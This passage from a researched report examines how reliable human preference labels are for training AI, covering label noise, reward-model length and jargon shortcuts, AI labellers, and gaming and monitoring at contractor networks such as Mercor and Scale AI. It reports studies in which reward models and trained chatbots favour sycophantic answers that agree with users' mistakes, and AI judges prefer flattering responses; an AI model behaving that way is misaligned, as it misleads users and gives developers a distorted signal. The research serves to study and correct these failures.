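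- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a labeller who didn't read the text.
- A genuine preference reflects a person's real values or tastes.

Four proposed tests check whether a person's answers are consistent. A researcher can show the person the same item on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order in which things appear, or compare answers to several items that involve the same value. These tests miss differences in how people understand the question, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both answer consistently.

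Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Both scales went up to 100. The researchers counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Result | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
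| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Requests whose majority harm verdict changed without the less consistent people | Not tested | 18.6% |

The two PRISM percentages differ greatly, apparently because the second comes from a much wider pool. Of 43,933 similar pairs checked, 55% were inconsistent.

One person in the PRISM dataset gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content very different scores, and classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. That percentage covers only the contradictions, not all the labels. They also report that every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude, but this is almost inevitable because their definition depends on whether the content gives people anything to have an opinion about.

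PluriHarms compared people's scores for three pairs of requests that it judged to mean the same thing. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. The average scores for these two requests were 80 and 65, so people generally found one wording more alarming, and some may have seen a real difference between them.

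The 18.6% comes from splitting the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix gives these counts but doesn't explain how they relate to the 18.6%.

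The consistency measure may also have penalised careful people. It compares how much someone's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across a random selection of their scores. Someone who gives every privacy request 90 counts as highly consistent, while someone who gives mild requests 30 and intrusive ones 70 counts as less so. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score one request about student records higher than another, and the averages were 51 and 28. Their filter may therefore have favoured people who condemn whole topics, which would also help explain why the "consistent" half was harsher. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

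Inattention is a simpler explanation for the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks also contradict themselves, but someone can pass those checks and still skim the hard items. Age, income, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a buyer couldn't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Having 15 to 20 repeats would usually expose someone who always guesses, but according to the calculations in the section on economic theory, a buyer needs roughly 107 to 330 to identify someone who guesses on one pair in five.

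### Second opinions on Anthropic's labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) also re-checked the labels that Anthropic collected in 2022, mostly from Mechanical Turk workers. They scored the responses with eight reward models that had done well on a standard test, then counted how many of the eight preferred the response the worker had chosen.

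| Reward models that agreed with the worker | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Just over a quarter of the labels had little or no support. In one case with no support, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the worker preferred the response that suggested asking the dog, rather than the one that suggested a bed and toys.

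Reward models can be wrong too, and if the eight models learned from similar data, their votes are not independent. Yeh and colleagues mention UltraFeedback as typical of the data used to train such models. According to Wu (2026) in *Aligning to Illusions*, UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, and correcting the ratings would change the preferred response in nearly half its examples.

Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people re-label 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. When these people overruled a label that no reward model supported, the original was a clear mistake 64% of the time. The other disagreements involved matters of taste, different standards or two bad responses. Clear mistakes in this group make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%), though the labels with low support probably include others. If labellers made these mistakes by guessing, they would also have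 guessed right on roughly as many clear pairs.

The new labellers could also answer "both are bad", and often did for the harmlessness pairs. The original dataset has no such label, so some of its choices that look careless may have been between two bad options.

Other estimates differ widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in Anthropic's dataset but 3.6% in HelpSteer, which people also labelled. When Wu had 50 people on Prolific judge pairs from Anthropic's dataset, they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, not much more than chance.

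Piece rates can't be the only cause of disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students re-label 720 items from the same dataset as part of a course, after an hour of training. The students had no financial reason to rush, and their grades didn't depend on how often they agreed. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of saying that neither was better.

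Two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs when choosing directly, compared with 54% when their answers were inferred from ratings, so asking for a choice did little to reduce disagreement. A student's choice matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, though most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

The sets of pairs that caused strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a fixed set of pairs is too close to call, because some of the difficulty comes from how the buyer asks the question.

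### How random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose mistakes reverse a share f of the labels at random. On any pair, the recorded vote moves towards an even split:

recorded share for A = ½ + (1 − 2f) × (true share for A − ½)

For the goldfish poems, the true share is 73%. A worker who guesses gets half the labels wrong by this standard, so reversing 30% of the labels has the same effect as guessing 60% of them.

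| Labels reversed | Equivalent share of guesses | Recorded share for A | Score gap the reward model learns | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 68% | 0.8 | 1.7 times as many |
| 30% | 60% | 59% | 0.4 | 7.7 times as many |
| 45% | 90% | 52% | 0.1 | About 127 times as many |

The last column shows how many labels the developer needs to be equally sure that A is better. Random mistakes never change the order of the two poems as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, but the number of labels needed rises steeply as the share of mistakes nears half.

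Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They had small language models write summaries and chat responses, used a larger reward model to label which responses were better, and treated those labels as correct. They reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the small models on the altered data. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the original model's.

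Each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still improved the models at 45% noise but made them worse at 50%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that discarding uncertain pairs helped when mistakes were more common on close comparisons, even though the best filter removed more than half the data. It didn't help when mistakes were equally likely on all pairs. But they identified the uncertain pairs using the same reward model that defined the right answers, and a real buyer of labels wouldn't have that model.

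Wu applied the same idea to reward models trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy on held-out labels changed much less, and reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy measures only whether the model puts two responses in the right order, and random mistakes in the labels shrink the gap between their scores long before they change the order.

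*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience to bad labels. Average accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions.

A developer who looks only at scores during training might miss the damage from bad labels. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests, selected the response each reward model scored highest, and rescored it with the model trained on unaltered labels. When half the labels were reversed, the selected responses were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores for its selections still rose as the number of responses to choose from increased.

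Random mistakes in the labels also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, which the simple formula doesn't predict. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the labels. Random reversals contain no information about length, so the model seems to rely more on length when the labels are less informative.

Mistakes on close pairs did the most harm in Wu's experiment. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Gao, Alon and Metzler had found no significant difference between types of noise at the same rate. The results may differ because the labels on close pairs in their experiment were at worst random, while Wu reversed every label in his chosen group, a systematic error that more labels of the same kind would not average out.

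### How a reward model learns a shortcut

To see how a shared shortcut affects a whole dataset, suppose careful workers choose the better response 73% of the time, and the better response is longer in half the pairs. Other workers don't read the responses and either guess or always choose the longer one. The reward model learns how many points to give a response for being better and how many for being longer.

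| Labels from workers who don't read | If they guess: points for better / longer | If they choose the longer: points for better / longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 / 0 | 0.89 / 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.77 / 0 | 0.81 / 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.67 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.47 / 0 | 0.65 / 1.21 |

These figures follow from the Bradley-Terry formula. Guessing by labellers reduces the reward for quality but doesn't add a reward for length. When 20% of labels come from people who choose the longer response, the reward model still ranks every pair correctly, so it might do well on an accuracy test, but it already gives length more than half as much weight as quality. When the share of these labels rises above about 32%, a longer but worse response scores higher than a shorter, better one.

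Training then exaggerates the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the idealised version of training that they study:

chance of a response after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × score)

β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving long answers half the time, and its long and short answers are equally good. If long answers score 0.47 points higher, training would make it give them about 62% of the time at β = 1 and 91% at β = 5. The chatbot can lengthen an answer even when it can't improve it.

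Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

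Some researchers suggest that sycophancy may be worse when the same person writes a request and judges the responses, because people may prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. Anthropic and Meta both collected labels this way, but nobody appears to have tested the idea. If it is right, even a fully attentive worker could produce this bias.

### Is a preference for length a shortcut?

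*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and that training greatly amplifies even a slight skew. Workers who choose by length would produce this skew, but so would careful workers who like detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations more highly and that some users ask for long answers.

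*Cheems* (2025) describes a project to build Chinese reward models. Its human labellers tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter one when the difference was very large. This suggests that they were not simply picking the longer response every time. The pattern was not very pronounced, though, and it describes one group of labellers.

To separate length from useful detail, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) edited responses to differ mainly in one feature, such as padding, lists or jargon. They compared the choices of four reward models with people's majority choices on 100 pairs for each feature. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

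The researchers then looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the data used to train these reward models. When only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, but in the edited pairs the reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Responses with jargon were chosen only 54.4% of the time in the training data, yet the reward models disagreed with people's judgements on more than half of the edited pairs for jargon. A small skew in the labels can therefore become a strong preference in the model, even when people don't share it.

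Correcting for length can make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods, one that balanced the training data by length and one that separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people preferred the longer response. In a March 2026 test on school maths questions, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and penalised it.

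Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the padded or jargon-filled response was the rejected one. The change reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without much change in performance on a standard test. Like the fix for gold questions, the method requires the developer to know which shortcut to look for.

### Overused words

Chatbots' overuse of certain words may have a similar origin. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after training on preferences and instructions. They had both versions continue thousands of scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before this training and 51.4 times after it. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

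To test whether labellers could be responsible, they made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries where AI companies often hire labellers, such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, and paid them the equivalent of $15 an hour. They excluded 158 people for failing items that told them which button to click, and others for not finishing or for working very fast. The remaining people preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

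The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward report. The test they describe as highly significant treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but tests whether the share of choices differs from zero instead of from 50%, which would mean no preference. Its results imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true share could be 50%.

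Juzek and Ward suggest that labellers who skim unfamiliar text may treat such words as a sign of quality, but that age or regional differences in English could also explain any preference for them. The two versions of Llama also differ in other parts of their training, so preference labels may explain only some of the increase.

### Buying labels from AI models

AI models can do the same comparisons for much less money. Suppose a developer pays $2 per million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Comparing two 300-word responses takes about 1,000 tokens, including the request and the instructions, so each label costs $0.002, compared with $0.20 for the worker in the earlier examples. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to $0.006. A million labels would cost $2,000 to $6,000 instead of $200,000.

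The error rates that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected from earlier papers don't clearly favour crowd workers or AI models as labellers. On one set of chatbot questions, crowd workers disagreed with the reference answers 19% to 37% of the time and AI models 15% to 34%. On Anthropic's dataset, AI models disagreed with the existing labels on roughly 28% to 30% of pairs, compared with 44% for people in Wu's study. The AI models may have disagreed less because they judged more carefully, or because they favoured the same surface features as the original workers. They could also have learned from Anthropic's labels, which are public.

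AI models also agree with one another more than people do, but this doesn't make them more accurate. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared several small models, counting the response that was more predictable to each model as its choice. Agreement between related models was mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.4 between students. When the researchers asked four models directly, their choices had a correlation of at most about 0.25 with the students'. The models had no more than 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

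Bharadwaj and colleagues found that larger models were biased too. As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This weakens Shapira and colleagues' argument that feedback from AI models or written rules could avoid labellers' biases. Written rules might still help, but AI models may have learned from people's labels to prefer flattering responses.

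Both people and AI models can be led to defend a choice they didn't make. In Wu's study, the 50 people on Prolific chose between AI responses and then explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, they were shown the response they had rejected and told they had chosen it. They objected only 9% of the time. One person, asked to choose between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, later praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since paid workers have little reason to object. Either way, a plausible explanation is weaker evidence of careful judgement than it seems, which is a problem for buyers who ask workers to justify their choices.

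Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI models. Nine almost always corrected the false claim about what they had chosen, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the user urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. Hints in the instructions could therefore affect the labels an AI produces. The result doesn't show that the models' first choices were bad, because developers don't normally argue with an AI labeller.

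Automatic labels work best when someone can write down what counts as better. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) at Apple trained simulated figures to stand, walk and run. For some figures, 50 people compared each pair of movements, while for others a hand-written formula chose the better one. People's labels produced better results after the first round, when the movements looked almost random. The two methods then gave similar results until the last round, after which the formula did better, probably because people struggled to tell good movements apart. Metcalf and colleagues also judged the results with the same formula, which favoured the figures trained on it. No formula exists for choosing the better of two poems, so an AI labeller has to rely on what it has learned about people's tastes.

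An AI labeller's mistakes are at least easier to study than those of a crowd, whose habits can change whenever its members do. A developer can measure a model's length bias by testing it on thousands of pairs of responses that differ only in length, and can catch a preference for position by swapping the order of the responses. *Cheems* found that GPT-4o favoured the second response, but found no preference for position in its human labellers. However, all the labels from one AI model share the same biases, no matter how many are collected.

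An AI model's training also can't reflect later changes in people's tastes. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, people preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have started to dislike the word, as happened with "delve", though they hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data. If they are right, an AI labeller trained on older preferences could keep rewarding "nuanced" until someone collected new preferences from people.

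## Reports from the contractor networks that replaced open marketplaces

Contractor networks such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI screen workers before hiring them and often pay by the hour, so workers gain less from rushing than on Mechanical Turk. But leaked documents, lawsuits and interviews describe AI-written submissions, traded accounts and hurried reviewers on the networks too. Projects also stop without warning, so workers have less reason to protect a good record.

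### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. It told existing users that the change would not affect them, and The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported that they could keep using the site but that Amazon would add no new features. About four weeks later, Amazon announced that it would close the site on 30 September.

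Amazon said only that it had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The article also cites the 2023 estimate that up to 46% of workers used AI, but Amazon didn't mention AI use or poor data. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker and Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that the site had been in decline for years. She said Amazon had put less into improving it while rivals arrived, and many workers had left for them. Some insurance and travel companies still relied on the site and had 35 days to find a replacement.

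The closure also made workers' approval rates useless. Requesters had until 30 October to review outstanding work, and the system automatically approved anything they had not reviewed, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). During that last month, a rejection could still deny a worker payment, but it could no longer affect their access to future tasks. Amazon announced no way for workers to transfer their approval rates to another site, so someone with ten years of accepted work had to start again as a newcomer.

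### Who gets in

Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs site that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. So many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data that it changed its business. It now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or about $133 each on average.

A newcomer to Mechanical Turk could start work with a displayed approval rate of 100%. According to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, every applicant to Mercor first has a 20-minute video interview with an AI program that goes through their résumé and asks follow-up questions. Some roles also require a written exercise.

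This makes it harder for a banned worker to return under a new name, so the threat of a ban should deter more people. But like OpenAI's four-part test, an interview measures people only while they are applying. Applicants can also retake the interview up to three times, which lets weak candidates practise.

The networks sell their workers' expertise, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on a labour researcher's blog, casilli.fr, argues that Scale AI used its most qualified recruits to impress customers while other people did the work. Leaked documents, described below, give this some support, but they cover only one Scale AI programme.

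### Hourly pay with a time limit

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it gives workers a reason to work slowly or to claim hours they spent on something else. Mercor therefore has contractors install Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers.

The most detailed account of this monitoring comes from Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge that Longreads summarises. They told him Mercor could deduct time the software classed as unproductive. If a worker didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared asking whether they had been working. Most interviewees used pseudonyms, and people with complaints may have been keener to talk. But several described the same practices, so these probably weren't isolated cases.

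Typing is a poor measure of careful judgement, because someone can spend minutes reading two long responses without touching a key, and checking a fact can take longer. A worker could also avoid the message by making pointless edits.

Managers also set target times and threatened to drop people who worked too slowly. This makes hourly pay more like a piece rate. For example, a task might pay $50 an hour and have a target of 3.5 hours, but take five hours to do carefully or 1.5 hours with a chatbot.

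| How the worker does the task | Hours worked | Hours claimed | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully, claiming all the time | 5 | 5 | $50, with a risk of dismissal |
| Carefully, stopping the clock at the target | 5 | 3.5 | $35 |
| With a chatbot, claiming only the time worked | 1.5 | 1.5 | $50 |
| With a chatbot, leaving the clock running | 1.5 | 3.5 | About $117 |

A former reality-TV writer told Dzieza that he turned off Insightful, the time-tracking software, while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid once he had passed the target time for a task. A retail expert, whose target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half, also turned the software off. She had to write requests that an AI model would fail to answer, so she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to do it, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

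Data companies say they need monitoring software partly to catch people who use AI, but it records nothing while it is off. Workers who switch it off aren't necessarily cheating, since they may want privacy. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, a Mercor contractor alleged that the monitoring software Insightful had captured his use of his bank account, health-insurance portals and around 240 other applications. According to Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*, which reprints parts of a Wall Street Journal report on the case, he said nobody had clearly told him the software would record anything beyond his Mercor work.

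People who rate AI responses for Google have described similar pressure. In September 2025, The Guardian interviewed 10 current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies thousands of raters to Google. One said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes, according to the passage quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Contractors on OpenAI's *WebGPT* project took 10 minutes per comparison on average, so a 10-minute limit would have cut many of those comparisons short.

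Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that the company had promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that he also alleged the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated.

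Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle, and a court gave the deal preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. No court has decided whether the claims about screenshots and docked pay were true.

### Checklists and layers of reviewers

The networks have also changed what many workers produce. According to Dzieza, AI developers began to worry that training on people's ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but made too many mistakes. Models improved faster at programming, because software can automatically test whether code works. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good response must contain, to test other kinds of work in a similar way.

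A rubric for a poem about an optimistic goldfish might require at most twelve lines, a goldfish that hopes for something, and a cheerful ending. Some workers write the rubrics, while others check them, grade AI responses against them, or write ideal responses for the AI to learn from. On one Mercor project, workers took several hours to write a request, an ideal response and a rubric, and the work then went to reviewers.

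Those expert reviewers can see when a requirement in a rubric is wrong or missing, whereas a worker who clicks on the longer of two responses leaves no record of why. Random guessing therefore no longer earns money, but asking a chatbot to write the rubric becomes more tempting, because the task is long and a chatbot can produce a plausible checklist in seconds.

Rubrics also leave out anything their writers can't put into words. Two goldfish poems could both meet every requirement above even though 73% of careful readers prefer one, so a developer who wants to know which poem people like still has to ask them.

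Some projects pay for "stumpers", which are requests that an AI model fails to answer properly. The company can run each request through the model, so a worker can't get paid for one that the model handles easily. But someone still has to judge whether the answer is wrong, and a worker could make the model fail by writing a confusing request, which would be of little use for training.

A second layer of review helps only if it catches what the first misses. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of AI-written rubrics. If their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both, but if both look only for the same signs of AI writing, they miss the same rubrics and 30% get through.

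Rushed reviewers may also reward length, because counting words is quicker than checking whether a financial model makes sense. In the April 2026 lawsuit against Mercor, another plaintiff, Thitipun Srinarmwong, described writing in a way that protected confidential information, only for reviewers to criticise the work as too short and vague. According to Law in Action, the suit also alleged that managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their own firms, provided they redacted or slightly changed the source. If so, the review process gave workers a reason to copy an employer's documents instead of writing new ones.

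### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed report of gaming on a contractor network concerns Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI systems. In June 2025, the magazine Inc. published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises its findings.

The documents, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, describe workers submitting gibberish, false information and the AI-written reasoning mentioned in the section on AI use. Scale AI advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Memos and guidelines also called for rejecting or removing workers from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

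Other claims rest on former workers' memories. One former worker said many people lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. A former manager at Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, said nobody verified degrees and there weren't enough staff to track down spammers. The manager also recalled Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were caught came back using software that hid their location.

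Scale AI replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received the work. The documents partly support this reply, since they contain instructions for finding and removing spam, but they also show that the company knew it had a problem. They don't show how much bad work reached Google, and Scale AI had a commercial reason to deny that any did. Landymore wonders whether the spam caused errors in AI Overviews, Google's summaries of search results, but gives no evidence of a connection.

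Banning whole countries is a crude way to stop gaming, because it removes careful workers along with careless ones and gives both a reason to use accounts registered elsewhere.

A developer that uses a contractor network also has to trust the network as well as its workers. On Mechanical Turk, the requester saw each answer and decided whether to pay for it. A network can review the work first, so it may know more about the quality than its customer does. If the customer pays by volume and can't check much of the work, the network can gain by passing on doubtful answers. Meta found with Llama 2 that the choice of supplier can matter a lot.

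Poor security at Scale AI may also have made gaming easier. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found confidential files the company had left open to the public. They included at least seven manuals for Google projects, which described the weaknesses of Google's chatbot Bard and told contractors how to deal with them. Someone without the right expertise could have used the manuals to work out what reviewers wanted, though the article doesn't report that anyone did.

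### Accounts for sale

Stricter screening makes an approved account valuable enough to sell. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and said it was still investigating. The main data companies said they ban resale and have safeguards against it.

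AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in European accounts. One Facebook post promised more than $1,000 a week. The article concludes that data companies are losing control over who does their work, and that criminal networks are taking over the management of accounts. The adverts are good evidence that people are trying to sell accounts, but some sellers may take the buyer's money without providing a working one. The number of Facebook groups doesn't show how many of the accounts work or what share of labels comes from them.

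If working accounts are easy to buy, bans deter shortcuts much less. In the example from the section on economic theory, a ban cost the worker $960, so a 3.75% chance of one was enough to deter an hour of shortcuts. If the worker can buy an equally good account for $200, a ban costs only $200, and the chance needed to deter the same shortcuts rises to 18%.

Traded accounts also mislead the developer about whose judgement it is buying. A company might pay for the opinions of lawyers in Germany and get those of whoever bought the lawyers' accounts. Gold questions could reveal that the person using an account doesn't know German law, but not that a preference came from someone other than the lawyer.

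### Dismissals without a reason

Workers on Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's platform, told Dzieza that the company often dismisses people without notice, and they log in to find no tasks. One man with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to respond with the right emotion, found that the support button had stopped working too. He never learned whether he had made mistakes, worked too many hours or done something else wrong.

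AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier, which suspended the worker's account for an alleged policy breach after they had earned about $20 to $30. The worker said that Outlier paid nothing and gave no proper explanation. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. Without the company's records, an outsider can't tell whether the suspension was justified or a mistake.

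Companies may have good reasons not to explain how they catch people, since the details would help others avoid detection. But unexplained dismissals, like the apparently arbitrary suspensions described earlier, give workers less reason to be careful.

Lawsuits have made some of the workers' complaints public but have settled few of the facts. In May 2025, an annotator filed a proposed class action accusing Surge AI of misclassifying its workers as independent contractors to avoid paying the minimum wage and overtime (*AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The workers' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, say that Surge AI required unpaid training and gave workers little or no control over their deadlines, pay or projects.

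Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* adds that workers who approached the firm described having no way to appeal against an automated system that controlled their work and income. The firm uses the same page to look for new clients, so it has reasons to stress the worst cases.

Mercor faces similar claims. A worker filed a misclassification suit against it in Texas in May 2026, and Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is usually private, so if the judge agrees, the public may learn little about how Mercor manages and dismisses people.

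### Projects that end without warning

Dzieza's main interviewee, whom he calls Katya, had been on her first Mercor project for two days when the company paused it. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then emailed her on a Sunday evening to offer another project, with an introductory call in 45 minutes. That project had too little work for everyone, so people dropped everything and raced to claim new tasks when they appeared. Her third project paid $8 an hour less than the first and gave her the same time for harder tasks.

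Almost every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on. In November 2025, Mercor ended a large project for Meta and then offered the contractors similar work at lower pay, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. A graphic designer who had worked on the project told Dzieza that she had been tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour, and that the new project was the same job at $16. A Mercor spokesperson replied that this was project-based contract work that could pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

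AI developers cause much of the uncertainty. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry may buy a batch of data from chemists, then pause the project to see whether the model improves. It may then change the instructions, switch to another supplier or decide it has enough data. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the network estimated, it may cut pay or press people to work faster. Because the network pays no one between batches, it can also cheaply keep more workers on call than the project needs.

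A worker with a master's in linguistics had a year of steady work writing rubrics for requests that the model couldn't handle. He had submitted three or four a week, but as the model improved, he struggled to find such requests. By late 2025 he could barely manage one a week, and the project ended.

Short projects weaken the threat of dismissal. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour for 20 hours a week, and their next best job pays $20, so losing the project costs them $600 for each week it would have lasted. By claiming five hours they didn't work, they make an extra $250 this week. If the chance that the project ends in any given week is h, the expected number of further weeks is:

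expected further weeks = (1 − h) / h

| Chance that the project ends each week | Expected further weeks | Cost of dismissal | Chance of dismissal needed to deter padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | $11,400 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 4 | $2,400 | 10.4% |
| 50% | 1 | $600 | 41.7% |

On a project that has a 50% chance of ending each week, the company has to catch padded hours almost 20 times as often as on a stable one. With a higher hourly rate, workers would lose more if dismissed, but they would also gain more from each padded hour.

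A good record could restore the deterrent if it led to more work. Suppose that nine in ten workers with good records in the last row moved straight to another project at the same pay whenever one ended. Their chance of losing work in any week would fall from 50% to 5%, and the company would again need only a 2.2% chance of catching padding to deter it.

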